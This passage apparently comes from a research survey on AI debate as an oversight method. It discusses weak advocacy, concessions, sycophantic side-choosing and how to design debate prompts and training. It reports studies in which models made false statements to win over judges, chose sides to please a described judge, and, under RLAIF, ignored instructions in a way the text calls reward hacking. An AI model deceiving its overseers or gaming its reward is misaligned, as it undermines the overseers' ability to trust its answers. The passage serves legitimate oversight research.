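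Much of the disagreement depends on what the listener knows. The participants thought they were getting advice, and a false statement from an advisor is a deception. A debate judge knows that each side was assigned and hears from the other side too, so Bob's argument for 38.4 is more like a barrister's speech than a lie. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, makes a similar distinction. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, and it does not count arguing a side at a user's request as lying. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion on request. That applies more clearly to an argument against marriage than to an argument for the wrong answer to a sum.

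Under a rule like Anthropic's, a model can defend a false answer in a debate and still be honest, as long as the judge knows that the sides were assigned. But this permission applies more clearly to the choice of side than to everything the debater says. Bob could truthfully point out that taking 20% off 48 leaves 38.4, and let Alice explain why that is the wrong calculation. He could also invent a rule of arithmetic or misquote the problem, and the judge might believe him despite knowing that his side was assigned. Jones and colleagues found that models defending false answers almost always made false statements, and that very few conversations relied only on statements that were misleading but true.

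An experimenter who collects the model's private answer before assigning sides can give the judge a contested debate and still know which answer the model favoured. If the debater concedes anyway, the private answer helps to interpret the concession. A concession that returns to the private answer gives the overseer no new information, but a debater that concedes after privately favouring its assigned side may have met an argument it could not answer.

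## Testing whether models argue more weakly against their own beliefs

A debater can defend its side in every round and still argue it badly. Suppose Bob never admits that 38.4 is wrong, but loses to Alice nine times out of ten. He may be holding back because he believes the answer is 40, or 38.4 may be too hard to defend. His losses would look much the same in either case, so detecting weak advocacy takes an experiment that separates what the debater believes from how defensible its side is.

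### Why a low win rate is not enough

False answers are harder for anyone to defend. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the paid participants' answer 85% of the time when it was right and 35% when it was wrong. For Claude, the figures were 89% and 46%. The drop was larger for people (50 points) than for Claude (43 points), so Claude's drop alone doesn't show that it defended false answers half-heartedly.

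Much of the drop would have occurred even if the persuaders had said nothing. Quiz takers who worked alone were right 70% of the time, so a silent persuader would have "won" 70% of the time with right answers and 30% with wrong ones. Compared with people working alone, Claude raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15 when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders raised or lowered it by 8 points.

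Even these figures need care, because more quiz takers would have been right on their own than wrong, which left more people to mislead than to correct. In net terms, Claude won over about 41% of those who would otherwise have been wrong and misled about 22% of those who would have been right. For human persuaders, the figures were 26% and 11%. False answers are still harder to defend on this measure, but at least as much for people as for Claude. The listener also matters, since Jones and colleagues found that true claims had little advantage when participants were unsure of their answers.

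The human comparison doesn't show whether Claude held back, because the paid participants may have argued less well for answers they thought were false. A better test would use questions where neither side has the advantage of defending the true answer.

### Measuring what a debater believes

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* uses subjective questions and defines lying as defending something one believes to be false, whereas earlier debate experiments treated any defence of a wrong answer as a lie. The researchers tested four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on 250 moral scenarios and 50 contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

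The researchers asked each model every question five times and treated its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145 of the 300 questions.

The researchers also measured how much each model's answers varied when they asked the same question six times. They used entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

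Here p is the share of the six replies that gave a particular answer, and the sum runs over the different answers. Six identical replies score 0, a five-to-one split scores 0.45, and the maximum with three possible answers is about 1.10. The models' averages ranged from 0.011 to 0.021. GPT-4o averaged 0.012, which is what it would score if one of its six replies differed from the rest on four of the 145 questions and all six matched on the others.

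The answers were therefore very stable, but they may not reflect firm beliefs, because the prompt told the models to take a clear stance and not to be neutral. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o was neutral on 84% of a set of moral dilemmas when the prompt offered that option, but on only 30% when it did not. Both studies drew dilemmas from the same collection. A model may thus pick the same side every time it has to choose, but treat the question as open when allowed to. The debate researchers acknowledge that their measure of belief is relatively weak.

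They then had every pair of models debate each question twice, swapping sides in between. Each debater wrote three speeches of up to about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate twice, the second time with the order of the arguments reversed, which made 24 judgments per question. The prompt forbade the debaters to concede or abandon their side, so any difference should come mainly from how well they argued.

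### More wins, but not better arguments

The researchers rated the debaters with the Elo system from chess. If two debaters have ratings A and B, the first should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

To test whether belief mattered, the researchers rated each model as two players, one defending the model's belief and the other arguing against it. Debaters with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead gives the higher-rated one a 64% chance. All four models had higher ratings when they defended what they believed.

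The same was true when the debaters spoke in turn, although the judge then tended to favour whoever spoke second. In that format, Claude Sonnet 4 defending its beliefs was rated about as highly as o3 defending its own. Claude's overall rating was lower than o3's because it did much worse when arguing against its beliefs. When the models acted as consultants, with no opponent present, they also won more often with their preferred side.

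A second test gave evidence against weak advocacy, although the first result had suggested it. The researchers showed GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments that the same model had written on opposite sides of a question, without saying which side the model believed. GPT-5-chat more often chose the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and having better evidence. Arguments against a model's belief were also slightly more aggressive towards the opponent. If the model were holding back, these arguments would be expected to be less clear, relevant and aggressive, and to have worse evidence.

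The researchers suggest that lying takes people more effort and leads them to tell more elaborate stories, which might read as better arguments, but they say it is unclear whether this applies to AI. The paired arguments also defended different positions, and any writer could give more evidence for a position that needs more explaining. Still, the ratings are hard to reconcile with the idea that models lost because they wrote worse arguments when arguing against their own beliefs.

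### A judge who may have agreed already

The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have preferred the debaters' own side before reading anything. On average, it chose the same side in 84.5% of the 24 judgments of a question. Random choices would give about 58%, because they rarely split exactly in half. The side therefore strongly affected the verdict, whoever was defending it.

Having every model argue both sides does not solve this problem. One of the questions asks whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. Suppose o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 both believe the trainer should not. In one debate o3 defends honesty and Claude defends the false claim, and in the next they swap. Swapping fairly tests which model is more persuasive, but in both debates the model arguing for its belief is the one defending honesty. If the judge favours honesty, that model tends to win even if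 both models put equal effort into both sides.

If o3 and Claude held different beliefs about a question, both would defend their own beliefs in one debate and argue against them in the other. A debater arguing for its belief can therefore face one arguing against its belief only when the two models agree. Every direct comparison between arguing for a belief and arguing against it is therefore also a comparison between two positions, one of which both debaters prefer.

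A rough calculation shows how large the resulting bias could be. Let s be how often the judge picks its favoured side of a question, and m the share of questions on which the debaters' shared belief matches that side. If models argue equally well for both sides, a debater defending its belief wins with probability

w = m × s + (1 − m) × (1 − s)

With s at 0.845 and m assumed to be 0.8, w is about 71%. That would produce an Elo gap of around 150 points even without any weak advocacy. For comparison, the strongest and weakest of the four models were 199 points apart overall.

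The judge and the debaters probably agreed on many of the questions. The researchers wanted questions without an agreed answer, but they kept only those on which all four models were consistent, which may have favoured the easy ones. The remaining questions included whether a judge should take a bribe and whether to mock someone who can't reach a high shelf. The losing side of such a question is hard for anyone to defend, much like 38.4.

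However, the 84.5% figure fits weak advocacy too. If all the models argued badly for the side they disbelieved, an open-minded judge would also nearly always choose the other side. Telling the explanations apart requires knowing the judge's own opinion, which the researchers did not measure, although they thought it had played a substantial role. They could have asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each question before it saw a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) later did this with its judges.

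Radharapu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because they tested the same model on similar questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku took a side on about 60% of the moral dilemmas when it could have called them debatable, so it apparently had opinions on many of them. When it judged debates about them, it declared a tie only 1% of the time. Radharapu and colleagues also conclude that judges keep their initial stance whichever models are debating. Their main evidence is that the rate of ties hardly changed when they swapped the debaters, which does not show that the same side kept winning.

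The judge's preference seems the better explanation for most of the gap in wins, mainly because GPT-5-chat did not rate the losing arguments as worse. The experiment does not rule out some weak advocacy, though. A fairer test would have two models, one that holds a position and one that does not, defend that position against the same opponent. The judge's bias would then affect both advocates equally, and repeating the test over many questions would even out differences in skill.

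### Choosing a side to please the judge

Letting models pick their own side may not prevent weak advocacy, because they sometimes pick a side that contradicts their stated beliefs. Part of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* asked models which side they wanted to defend and described a judge who would probably disagree with them. For example, a model that had put duty ahead of revenge was told that the judge was a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often chose the side that the judge would favour. Without a description of the judge, they rarely departed from their stated beliefs.

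The researchers call this sycophancy, but the prompt told the models to convince the judge and win. Choosing an easier audience is a reasonable way to do that and doesn't mean that a model's beliefs have changed. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often as consultants, with no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

The strategy rested on false information, because the judge who decided the debates was told to be objective and did not play the character. A model that switched sides to win may have made winning harder. A side chosen after the model hears about the contest or the judge may reflect the judge's description more than the model's opinion. Researchers should therefore ask the model privately what it believes before mentioning either, and not just before telling it which side it will argue.

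### Debaters who grow surer of winning

If models were reluctant to defend sides they had not chosen, their private assessments of the debate might show it. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, assigned ten models to sides in 60 debates about public policy. After each of three speeches, every model privately stated its chance of winning, as a bet from 0 to 100. The average bet rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the last.

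Since only one side can win, two accurate estimates of the chance of winning should add up to about 100%. The average total was 167% at the end of the debates, and in 61.7% of debates both estimates were at least 75%. Confidence rose even when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt stated that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

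This differs from free-answer debate, where models often abandon correct answers after reading others' views. A model with an assigned side seems to treat opposing arguments as something to rebut, and it becomes more confident. But a model can expect to win with a case it doesn't believe, as a lawyer can. Prasad and Nguyen did not measure the models' own views on the motions, so their results show only that assigning a model a side does not generally make it pessimistic about winning.

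The bets are also too inaccurate to reveal weak advocacy directly. A debater that leaves out its best argument may still report an 80% chance of winning. A more informative test would compare the same model's bets on sides it believes and sides it rejects, and ask it separately which side is right. If its confidence rose equally on both, its expectation of winning would have little to do with its belief.

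### Equally good arguments, or equally generic ones

Radharapu and colleagues tested whether models can argue both sides of contested questions. They had models write up to 100 words for each side, and another copy of the model scored each text from 0 to 10. The scores for the two sides differed by 1.13 points on average. They conclude that models can generally argue equally well for either side.

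The two sides' scores differed by an average of 1.13 points, counting every difference as positive whichever side scored higher. Arguments against a model's belief could therefore have scored at most 1.13 points lower on average, and only if they never scored higher than the other side. But most texts received high scores, so a one-point gap might be enough to decide which side a judge preferred. Another copy of the model had also checked that neither text conceded to the other side, and a debater in a live debate might not have that check.

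Similar scores might also mean that the model's arguments were equally bland on both sides. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23,381 essays by language models with 1,487 that people had written for the *New York Times* and *Boston Review* on the same questions. In the newspaper debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of the human essays took a strong stance, compared with 63.4% of the essays by models that could choose their position.

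The supporting arguments differed more. Among essays that made the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People tended to use specific cases, such as the damage from Hurricane Sandy, while models more often appealed to unnamed research or offered a hedged general principle. Giving the models a person's main argument, background and tone only partly solved this. When five models wrote from the same person's position, 6.8% of their supporting points were unique.

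These were essays rather than debates, and an unusual argument is not always a good one. Still, a debater that relies on generalities gives the judge little to check and its opponent little to refute. This would be weak advocacy even if the model believed its side. Comparing the model's arguments for the two sides would not reveal this weakness, because both would fall short of the best available case by about the same amount.

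Having another model grade the arguments may not reveal the problem either. Kim and colleagues gave six automatic evaluators pairs of essays that made the same main argument, one written by a person and the other by a model. Five of the evaluators preferred the models' essays, in 89% to 100% of the debates tested. This weakens the evidence from both GPT-5-chat and the 0-to-10 scores, since models may give higher ratings to the kind of argument that models tend to write. Human readers who know the subject would be better able to notice a missing argument.

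### Inability and unwillingness

A model may argue a side badly because it lacks the skill or evidence to do better, or because it has a better argument and is unwilling to use it. A new prompt might get an unwilling model to try harder, but it can't supply an argument that the model is incapable of finding.

In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that GPT-4 debated much worse than people, which raised the question of whether models argue more weakly against their own beliefs. Human judges rated how directly debaters answered each other, and GPT-4 averaged 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for people. GPT-4 also quoted about a third as much new material from the story in each round as people did. In debates, 35% of what it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for people.

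Judges were right 78% of the time after GPT-4's debates and 84% after human ones. That difference could be due to chance, but the judges' scores also took account of their confidence and the length of the debate:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

Here p is the probability that the judge gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who gave each answer 50% at the start and asked for no more rounds would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after human debates and −1.20 after GPT-4's, so on average they would have scored better in GPT-4's debates by giving each answer 50% at the start.

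When GPT-4 was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended a wrong answer and only 74% if it defended the right one. Human consultants defending wrong answers deceived the judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 often lied so badly that judges could tell, which made consultancy look safer than it would be with a better liar. Its weak defence of right answers made consultancy look less safe, because judges could not be sure that it wasn't lying.

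Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have been a poor liar because it lacked skill, was poorly prompted or had been trained to be honest. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. Honesty training is unlikely to explain the repeated quotations, though, since GPT-4 also repeated itself in debates, where half of the debaters were defending the truth.

Results from newer models make it less likely that language models are generally unable to defend falsehoods. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the paid human persuaders, and its lead was larger for false answers (10 percentage points) than for true ones (3 points). Claude also used more words and more expressions of complete certainty than people did. It may still have argued for the false answers less persuasively than it could have.

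To tell whether a model argues weakly because it is reluctant or because it is unable to do better, an experimenter could ask it, outside any debate, to list the strongest arguments for each side. If the list contains a good argument that the model never used in the debate, the model was able to find one, and might have left it out because of reluctance, poor strategy or a tight word limit. If the list is as thin as the speeches, the model may be unable to do better, or the side may have no good arguments. A list from people or from a stronger model would help to decide which.

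The most important case for an overseer is a debater that must defend a true answer it believes to be false, as Alice would if she had to argue for 40 while thinking the answer was 38.4. Subjective questions can't reproduce this case, because they have no true answer. An experimenter could instead choose factual questions that one model consistently gets wrong and another gets right, and have both defend the right answer against the same opponent. If the model that was wrong argues less well, it may be reluctant, or it may lack the knowledge needed to reach the right answer. Giving both models a correct worked solution would remove much of the difference in knowledge, but it might also convince the model that had been wrong, so the experimenter would have to ask for that model's private answer again before the debate.

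## Choosing questions and prompts that keep debaters opposed

An experimenter may never find out whether Bob argued badly because he was reluctant or because 38.4 is hard to defend. A better question can give him more arguments to use, and a better prompt can make him less reluctant. Most of the advice on choosing questions and prompts comes from researchers who noticed problems in their own debates, and few of them tested their remedies in controlled comparisons.

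### Questions that both sides can argue

Khan and colleagues recommend questions about long texts. Their stories averaged about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words, which gave both sides quotations to use and enough new material for three rounds. They also recommend pairing the correct answer with the most plausible wrong one, and dropping questions that many annotators considered unanswerable, because two debaters can oppose each other vigorously even when a question has no right answer.

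The choice of wrong answer also matters in questions without a text. In the concert problem, 38.4 comes from a mistake that people make, so Bob can show how he got there. No ordinary mistake leads to 71, so a model defending it could only invent a reason or give up. When Kenton and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into two-answer debates, they picked the wrong answer at random from the options, which will sometimes leave a debater with an answer that, like 71, no ordinary mistake would produce. A more plausible wrong answer should reduce concessions, but it also makes the judge's task harder, so improving the questions this way may lower accuracy.

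Carro and colleagues wrote both answers themselves, producing ten pairs of statements about each of ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. They took each true statement from a reliable source and wrote a false one of similar length and detail. Before any debate, human judges chose the true statement about 48% of the time. This suggests that the false statements were plausible, although the researchers had also balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a mistaken view of the topic.

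A debater may recognize a false statement that people would believe. Five commercial models serving as judges chose the true statement between 85% and 93% of the time without reading a debate. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, so they could probably identify the false side in most cases.

Choosing questions because they are arguable also limits what a debate can show. Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions. When only the debaters could read the source text, debate made most judges more accurate than they were alone, but judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. On maths, logic and science questions, where the judge and the debaters had the same information, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

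An overseer of a more capable model often needs help because the model has reasoned further, not because it has read a hidden text. So although stories are a good place to try out a prompt, a low concession rate on them is a poor guide to how often the same debaters will concede about algebra. Debaters may also use a suitable text badly. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong and traced about two-thirds of the errors to the debater with the right answer choosing poor quotations.

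### Instructions for assigned sides

Khan and colleagues advise giving both debaters the same prompt apart from the assigned answer. They warn that telling the debater with the wrong answer that its side is false, and suggesting ways to mislead the judge, makes models trained with RLHF more likely to give up. Such a prompt may also change that debater's tone, which could let a judge recognise the false side. It also can't be used on a question that nobody can answer, because the experimenter wouldn't know which debater should receive it.

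GPT-5 never conceded when Jones and colleagues gave it permission to lie, so newer models may be less likely to concede. But different prompts for the two sides would still give the judge a clue, and the experimenter would have to know the answer to write them.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can make models concede more often. When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of their consultant prompt, concessions affected a further 3% of all questions. Some changes that worked with Claude models did not work with GPT models, so they advise testing each change on every model family. A short trial can easily miss a problem of this size. If a prompt causes concessions on 3% of questions, a trial of 30 questions has a 40% chance of showing none, while a trial of 100 has about a 5% chance.

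Carro and colleagues told their debaters not to concede or abandon the assigned statement, and repeated this in the instructions for every turn. Jones and colleagues had also forbidden their models to change their answers, but suspected that the models followed this instruction less reliably as the context grew. Repeating the instruction every turn might help, but neither study tested this.

Two debaters can end up agreeing even when concession is forbidden. In one example from Carro and colleagues, the true statement is that the pandemic prevented a telescope project from capturing a new image of the black hole M87 in 2020. The false alternative is that the pandemic and a perceived lack of progress led researchers to suspend efforts to image black holes that year. A truthful debater assigned the false statement could spend three rounds explaining that the pandemic stopped observations in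 2020, and its opponent would say the same. Neither would concede, but the judge would read essentially the same argument from both.

Carro and colleagues thought that models trained to be truthful might converge in this way, so they made each debater follow a fixed line of reasoning. The debater with the false statement had to argue from the claim that capturing a direct image of a black hole is impossible, and its opponent from the claim that scientists have already captured one. Each had to keep to its claim "even if it conflicts with your prior knowledge".

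One drawback of this rule is that it makes the false side defend a bolder falsehood, which a judge who remembers seeing a picture of a black hole can reject without weighing the arguments. The experimenter must also match each answer with a broader claim in advance, which is easy for a handwritten question and much harder for one that nobody can answer. The remark about prior knowledge appears in both debaters' prompts, so it doesn't reveal which side is false, but it comes close to the kind of hint that Khan and colleagues advise against. A simpler precaution is to choose two answers that allow no shared position, such as 40 and 38.4.

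The effect of each rule is also unclear, because Carro and colleagues did not run the same debates without the rules. Comparing the debates with consultancies doesn't isolate that effect, because the consultants followed the same two rules. In that comparison, human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debates and fell from 51% to 49% after consultancies. To test the rules directly, researchers could run the debates with neither rule, with each rule alone and with both, and count the concessions and points of agreement.

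### How agreeable debaters should be

Free-answer debate is meant to let debaters drop wrong answers, so a ban on conceding would defeat that purpose. The experimenter instead has to decide how readily debaters should agree. Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" at level 1 to a "peacemaker" at level 8, and tried the possible combinations in debates between two models.

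On CommonsenseQA, two copies of Qwen3-32B scored 83.62% without any such prompt. Across 45 combinations, their accuracy ranged from 81.98% to 83.87%, so with the best one they answered three more of the 1,221 questions correctly. Qwen debating Llama scored 81.00% without a prompt and between 78.95% and 82.06% across 81 combinations, a gain of 13 questions at best. Chance could easily produce gains this small, especially because the researchers chose the best combination using the same questions they used to measure it. Neither pair matched the 85.50% that Qwen scored alone.

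The drops are more convincing than the gains. Two copies of Qwen did worst when both were peacemakers, and the worst combinations in other groups also tended to be highly agreeable. But this is unsurprising, since the level 8 prompt tells a model to please the others even if it has to compromise factual accuracy.

Yao and colleagues recommend mixing troublemakers with peacemakers, because most of their best combinations were mixed. But Qwen and Llama did best on CommonsenseQA when both were troublemakers. The evidence for avoiding peacemakers is stronger than the evidence for adding one to a group.

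"Troublemaker" is also a misleading name, because the level 1 prompt contains instructions to put accuracy first and not to change views to please others, but no instruction to disagree. It resembles the instruction to maximise correct answers that failed to reduce harmful changes in the study by Wynn and colleagues. The same eight levels made little difference when Yao and colleagues applied them to the judge.

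They also advise stopping after two or three rounds, since sycophancy scores were lowest in the first round and rose later. Shorter debates use less compute, but this advice relies on the same automatic score that tends to count any change of answer as sycophancy.

Asking debaters to agree more sometimes helps. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, tested several debate formats with GPT-3.5. In the format introduced by Liang and colleagues, where one debater has to disagree with the other, the final answer was less accurate on average than the first debater's opening answer. Smit and colleagues then added the instruction "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time".

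On 376 questions from US medical licensing exams, asking for more agreement improved accuracy by about 15% in the format with a dissenter and by about 5% in the standard format of Du and colleagues. A third format hardly changed. With requested agreement set at 90%, the format with a dissenter went from the worst result on a larger medical set to the best of all the methods tested, including those without debate. The 90% setting was chosen using a subset of the same medical questions, so the result may somewhat overstate the improvement. The setting also worked with GPT-4 but did not work well with Mixtral.

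A model that sees one question at a time has no way to ensure that it agrees on 90% of them, so the percentage in the prompt presumably works as a general hint about how agreeable to be. The debaters did agree more often in the first round when the prompt asked for more agreement.

The pattern reversed on 50 trick arithmetic problems, where accuracy was higher when the second debater disagreed strongly. A simple calculation shows why the best level of disagreement depends on the questions. Suppose the first debater is right on 80 questions out of 100, and the second always gives a different answer. If the judge sides with the second debater on a fifth of those 80 questions, the group loses 16 right answers. If the second debater finds the right answer on half of the other 20, the group can gain at most 10. If the first debater is instead right on only 26 out of 100, GPT-3.5's rate on Liang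 and colleagues' trick problems, the group loses about five right answers under the same assumptions and could gain up to 37.

*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) provides newer evidence that forced disagreement can hurt performance. The standard debate format beat a single model on most question sets, but the adversarial format of Liang and colleagues sometimes scored below a single model, particularly when the debaters were weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes this to "divergent noise", meaning that conflicting arguments can disrupt a model's reasoning.

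An experimenter can check which case applies by asking the models similar questions with known answers. If their first answers are usually right, requiring one model to dissent will probably do more harm than good. A prompt that simply makes models resist their peers doesn't solve the problem either, because it suppresses helpful changes of answer as well as harmful ones.

### Rewriting the question during a debate

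Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, left the debaters' manner alone and rewrote the question when a debate went wrong. Their program checks each round for three signs:

- Most of the models keep their answers without reaching agreement.
- Most of the models swap answers with each other.
- A model adopts another's answer and gives an explanation that is more than 80% similar to it, according to an automatic measure of similarity.

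When any of these signs appears, a specially trained version of GPT-4o rewrites the question. The rewritten question is about 100 words long instead of 30, leaves out irrelevant details and suggests steps to follow. The researchers report that sycophancy fell by 7–30% and accuracy improved on most of their six question sets. A mixed team of models scored 82% on a set of difficult search problems, compared with 66% for the best earlier debate method. But on a set that requires combining facts from several sources, the best team scored 61%, while GPT-4o alone scored 64% by refining its answers and taking a vote.

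Most of the improvement may have come from clearer questions rather than better debate. When the questions were not rewritten, accuracy fell from 80% to 63% on the search problems and from 77% to 43% on trivia. The main comparison does not include a single model answering the rewritten questions, so it can't show how much the debate contributed. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that fewer rounds also give the models fewer chances to copy each other.

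The three signs help find transcripts worth reading, but they don't prove that anything went wrong. A model that correctly abandons 38.4 for 40 will probably give much the same explanation as its peer. In assigned-side debate, the first sign would appear whenever both debaters did their job. The rewriting method is also a poor fit for questions that nobody can answer, because its training relied on known answers.

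### Appointed and sincere dissenters

Committees have long appointed a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the prevailing view regardless of their own opinion. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) summarises research showing that this can lead to better and more creative decisions. But people can struggle to argue points they don't believe, and their objections may be superficial. Colleagues may also dislike them for always disagreeing.

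Even a devil's advocate who argues well may have less effect than a sincere dissenter. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award and learned that two others in the group also wanted to award little. Another member either agreed with them or argued for a large award. In some groups that dissenter was sincere, and in others the experimenter had openly asked for a devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter made the same scripted arguments, so any difference in their effect had to come from what the participants believed about the person making them.

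The participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers recorded the number of thoughts and which were the participants' own. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that in an earlier comparison of this kind, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. Their own study measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. It also varied whether the group knew the devil's advocate's real opinion, and whether that opinion matched the assigned one. Sincere dissent worked better than every version of the devil's advocate role.

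Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, while nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. If this applies to model debates, a judge who knows that the experimenter assigned the sides may take the arguments less seriously. Hiding the assignment would avoid this, but it would deceive the judge. A fairly simple experiment could measure the effect of this knowledge by showing two groups of judges the same transcripts and telling only one group that the debaters did not choose their sides.

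The comparison has limits, because these experiments measured how much people thought and what solutions they proposed. A debate judge only has to choose between two answers, and may do that well without new ideas. Models also don't suffer socially for disagreeing. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* cites a study in which a language model played devil's advocate for groups of people making risk predictions and improved their decisions under some conditions.

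An experimenter who wants models to disagree sincerely can ask several of them the question privately and choose two that give different answers. Each then defends its own answer rather than one it was assigned. This works only for questions on which the models differ, so if they share a misconception, no debater will argue for the truth. If one model writes much better than the other, the judge may also favor it for its writing.

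### Letting a debater choose its side

In the original design, debaters choose what to argue. Kenton and colleagues approximated this with a format they call open debate. One debater, the protagonist, defends the answer that the model gives to a direct question, and the other has to defend the alternative.

As with their filtered consultancies, they reused existing transcripts and identified which debater was defending the model's preferred answer. Every debate already had one such debater, because both debaters were copies of the same model and there were only two answers. Since the transcripts were unchanged, the new format cannot have made either debater argue better. It shows how often a judge goes along with the model's own choice, and whether the judge notices when that choice is wrong.

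The model's choices were right 88% of the time on questions with a source text, 84% on questions without one and 71% on questions with images. A judge who always sided with the protagonist would match these figures, so opposition improves overall accuracy only if it leads judges to reject more wrong choices than right ones. When the model is right 84% of the time, a drop of one percentage point in judges' accuracy on its right choices cancels a gain of about five points on its wrong ones. Judges can therefore catch more wrong answers in open debate without being more accurate overall. On questions with a source text, they were more accurate when the model argued alone for its own choice than in open debate.

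Open debate also requires the opponent to always defend an answer that the model rejected, which is the task that causes most of the trouble. If the opponent concedes or argues badly, the judge will tend to accept the protagonist's answer even when it is wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest a future version in which both debaters choose freely and may pick the same answer. Two copies of one model would usually agree and have nothing to debate, so this version makes more sense with models that often disagree.

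### A prompt to start from

The following prompt for assigned-side debate combines several of these precautions. Both debaters receive the same text apart from the assigned answer, and they receive it again at every turn.

> Question: [question]
>
> The two proposed answers are [answer 1] and [answer 2]. Argue for [assigned answer]. Another debater will argue for the other answer. The judge knows that neither of you chose your side.
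>
> Make the strongest case you can in 150 words. After the first round, begin with your opponent's most damaging point and answer it directly. Identify specific errors in your opponent's argument. Do not invent facts or quotations. Do not concede, change sides or propose a third answer. If you are unwilling to argue this side, reply only with "I decline".
>
> Transcript so far: [transcript]

Nobody has tested this exact wording, and two of its instructions carry risks. Forbidding invented facts protects the judge, but it may make a model less willing to defend a false answer. Offering a way to decline makes refusals easy to find before the judge sees them, but it may make refusals more common. An experimenter could try the prompt with and without each instruction. The transcript should include the debater's own earlier turns, since one small model gave in far more often in free-answer debate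 when its previous answer was hidden.

If Bob has to defend 38.4, several signs in the transcript suggest that the prompt has failed:

- He says that he now gets 40, offers a third number or proposes working out the answer together.
- Alice could accept everything he says. For example, he argues only that taking 20% off 48 leaves 38.4, which is true, and never claims that this answers the question.
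- Alice points out that 38.4 plus 20% is about 46, and his next turn doesn't mention it.
- His later turns repeat his opening in different words or reuse the same quotations.
- He refers to "the answer I was assigned" or apologises for his argument.

Alice's turns need the same checks. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers judge some debates themselves without knowing the answers, which makes it easier to notice when the debater on the false side is unconvincing or reveals that its answer is wrong. If the failures come from a few questions, as with the sourdough puzzle, a more plausible wrong answer may fix them. If they occur across many questions, the cause is more likely to be the prompt or the model.

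## Training debaters to hold their side

Prompting Bob to defend 38.4 leaves the model unchanged, whereas training adjusts its internal weights so that some kinds of reply become more likely and others less. If training rewards Bob each time the judge picks his answer, conceding, repeating his opening or ignoring Alice's check will almost never earn a reward. The experimenter doesn't have to foresee each of these failures and write a rule against it. Training can also teach skills that instructions can't, such as finding the most useful quotation in a long story.

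Rewards can even train a model to ignore its prompt. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, told a model to give wrong final answers to maths problems, while training rewarded it for convincing a weaker model that its answers were right. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model gives the ratings instead of a person.) At first the model obeyed, though it sometimes revealed that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Later in training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, probably because correct solutions made it easier to win.

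Unlike that model, Bob isn't free to change his answer, because he wins only if the judge picks 38.4. He has to make a better case for it or fool the judge, and training rewards both. A debater that never concedes may therefore still offer no real opposition.

### Early attempts to train advocates

In 2023, researchers trained versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. Earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote one argument and never saw the other side's. The same model argued for both answers. After each debate, training made arguments like the winning one more likely and arguments like the losing one less likely.

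Later versions of the model won more often than earlier ones. One researcher read about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them, and thought the model was learning to find the best evidence for whichever answer it had to defend. In one debate, about where a character named Dan took his companion, the right answer was a prison and the wrong one was a time machine factory. The debater with the wrong answer quoted genuine lines in which Dan finds a time machine company in a directory and points out a building, but left out the barred door they pass through. This argument was the most convincing of 16 drafts by the final version, so selection helped as well as training.

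The researchers did not report how often debaters conceded. They charted the ratings for right and wrong answers separately, but did not say how much each side gained. They also checked before training that the model would argue for wrong answers, so training may have had few refusals to remove.

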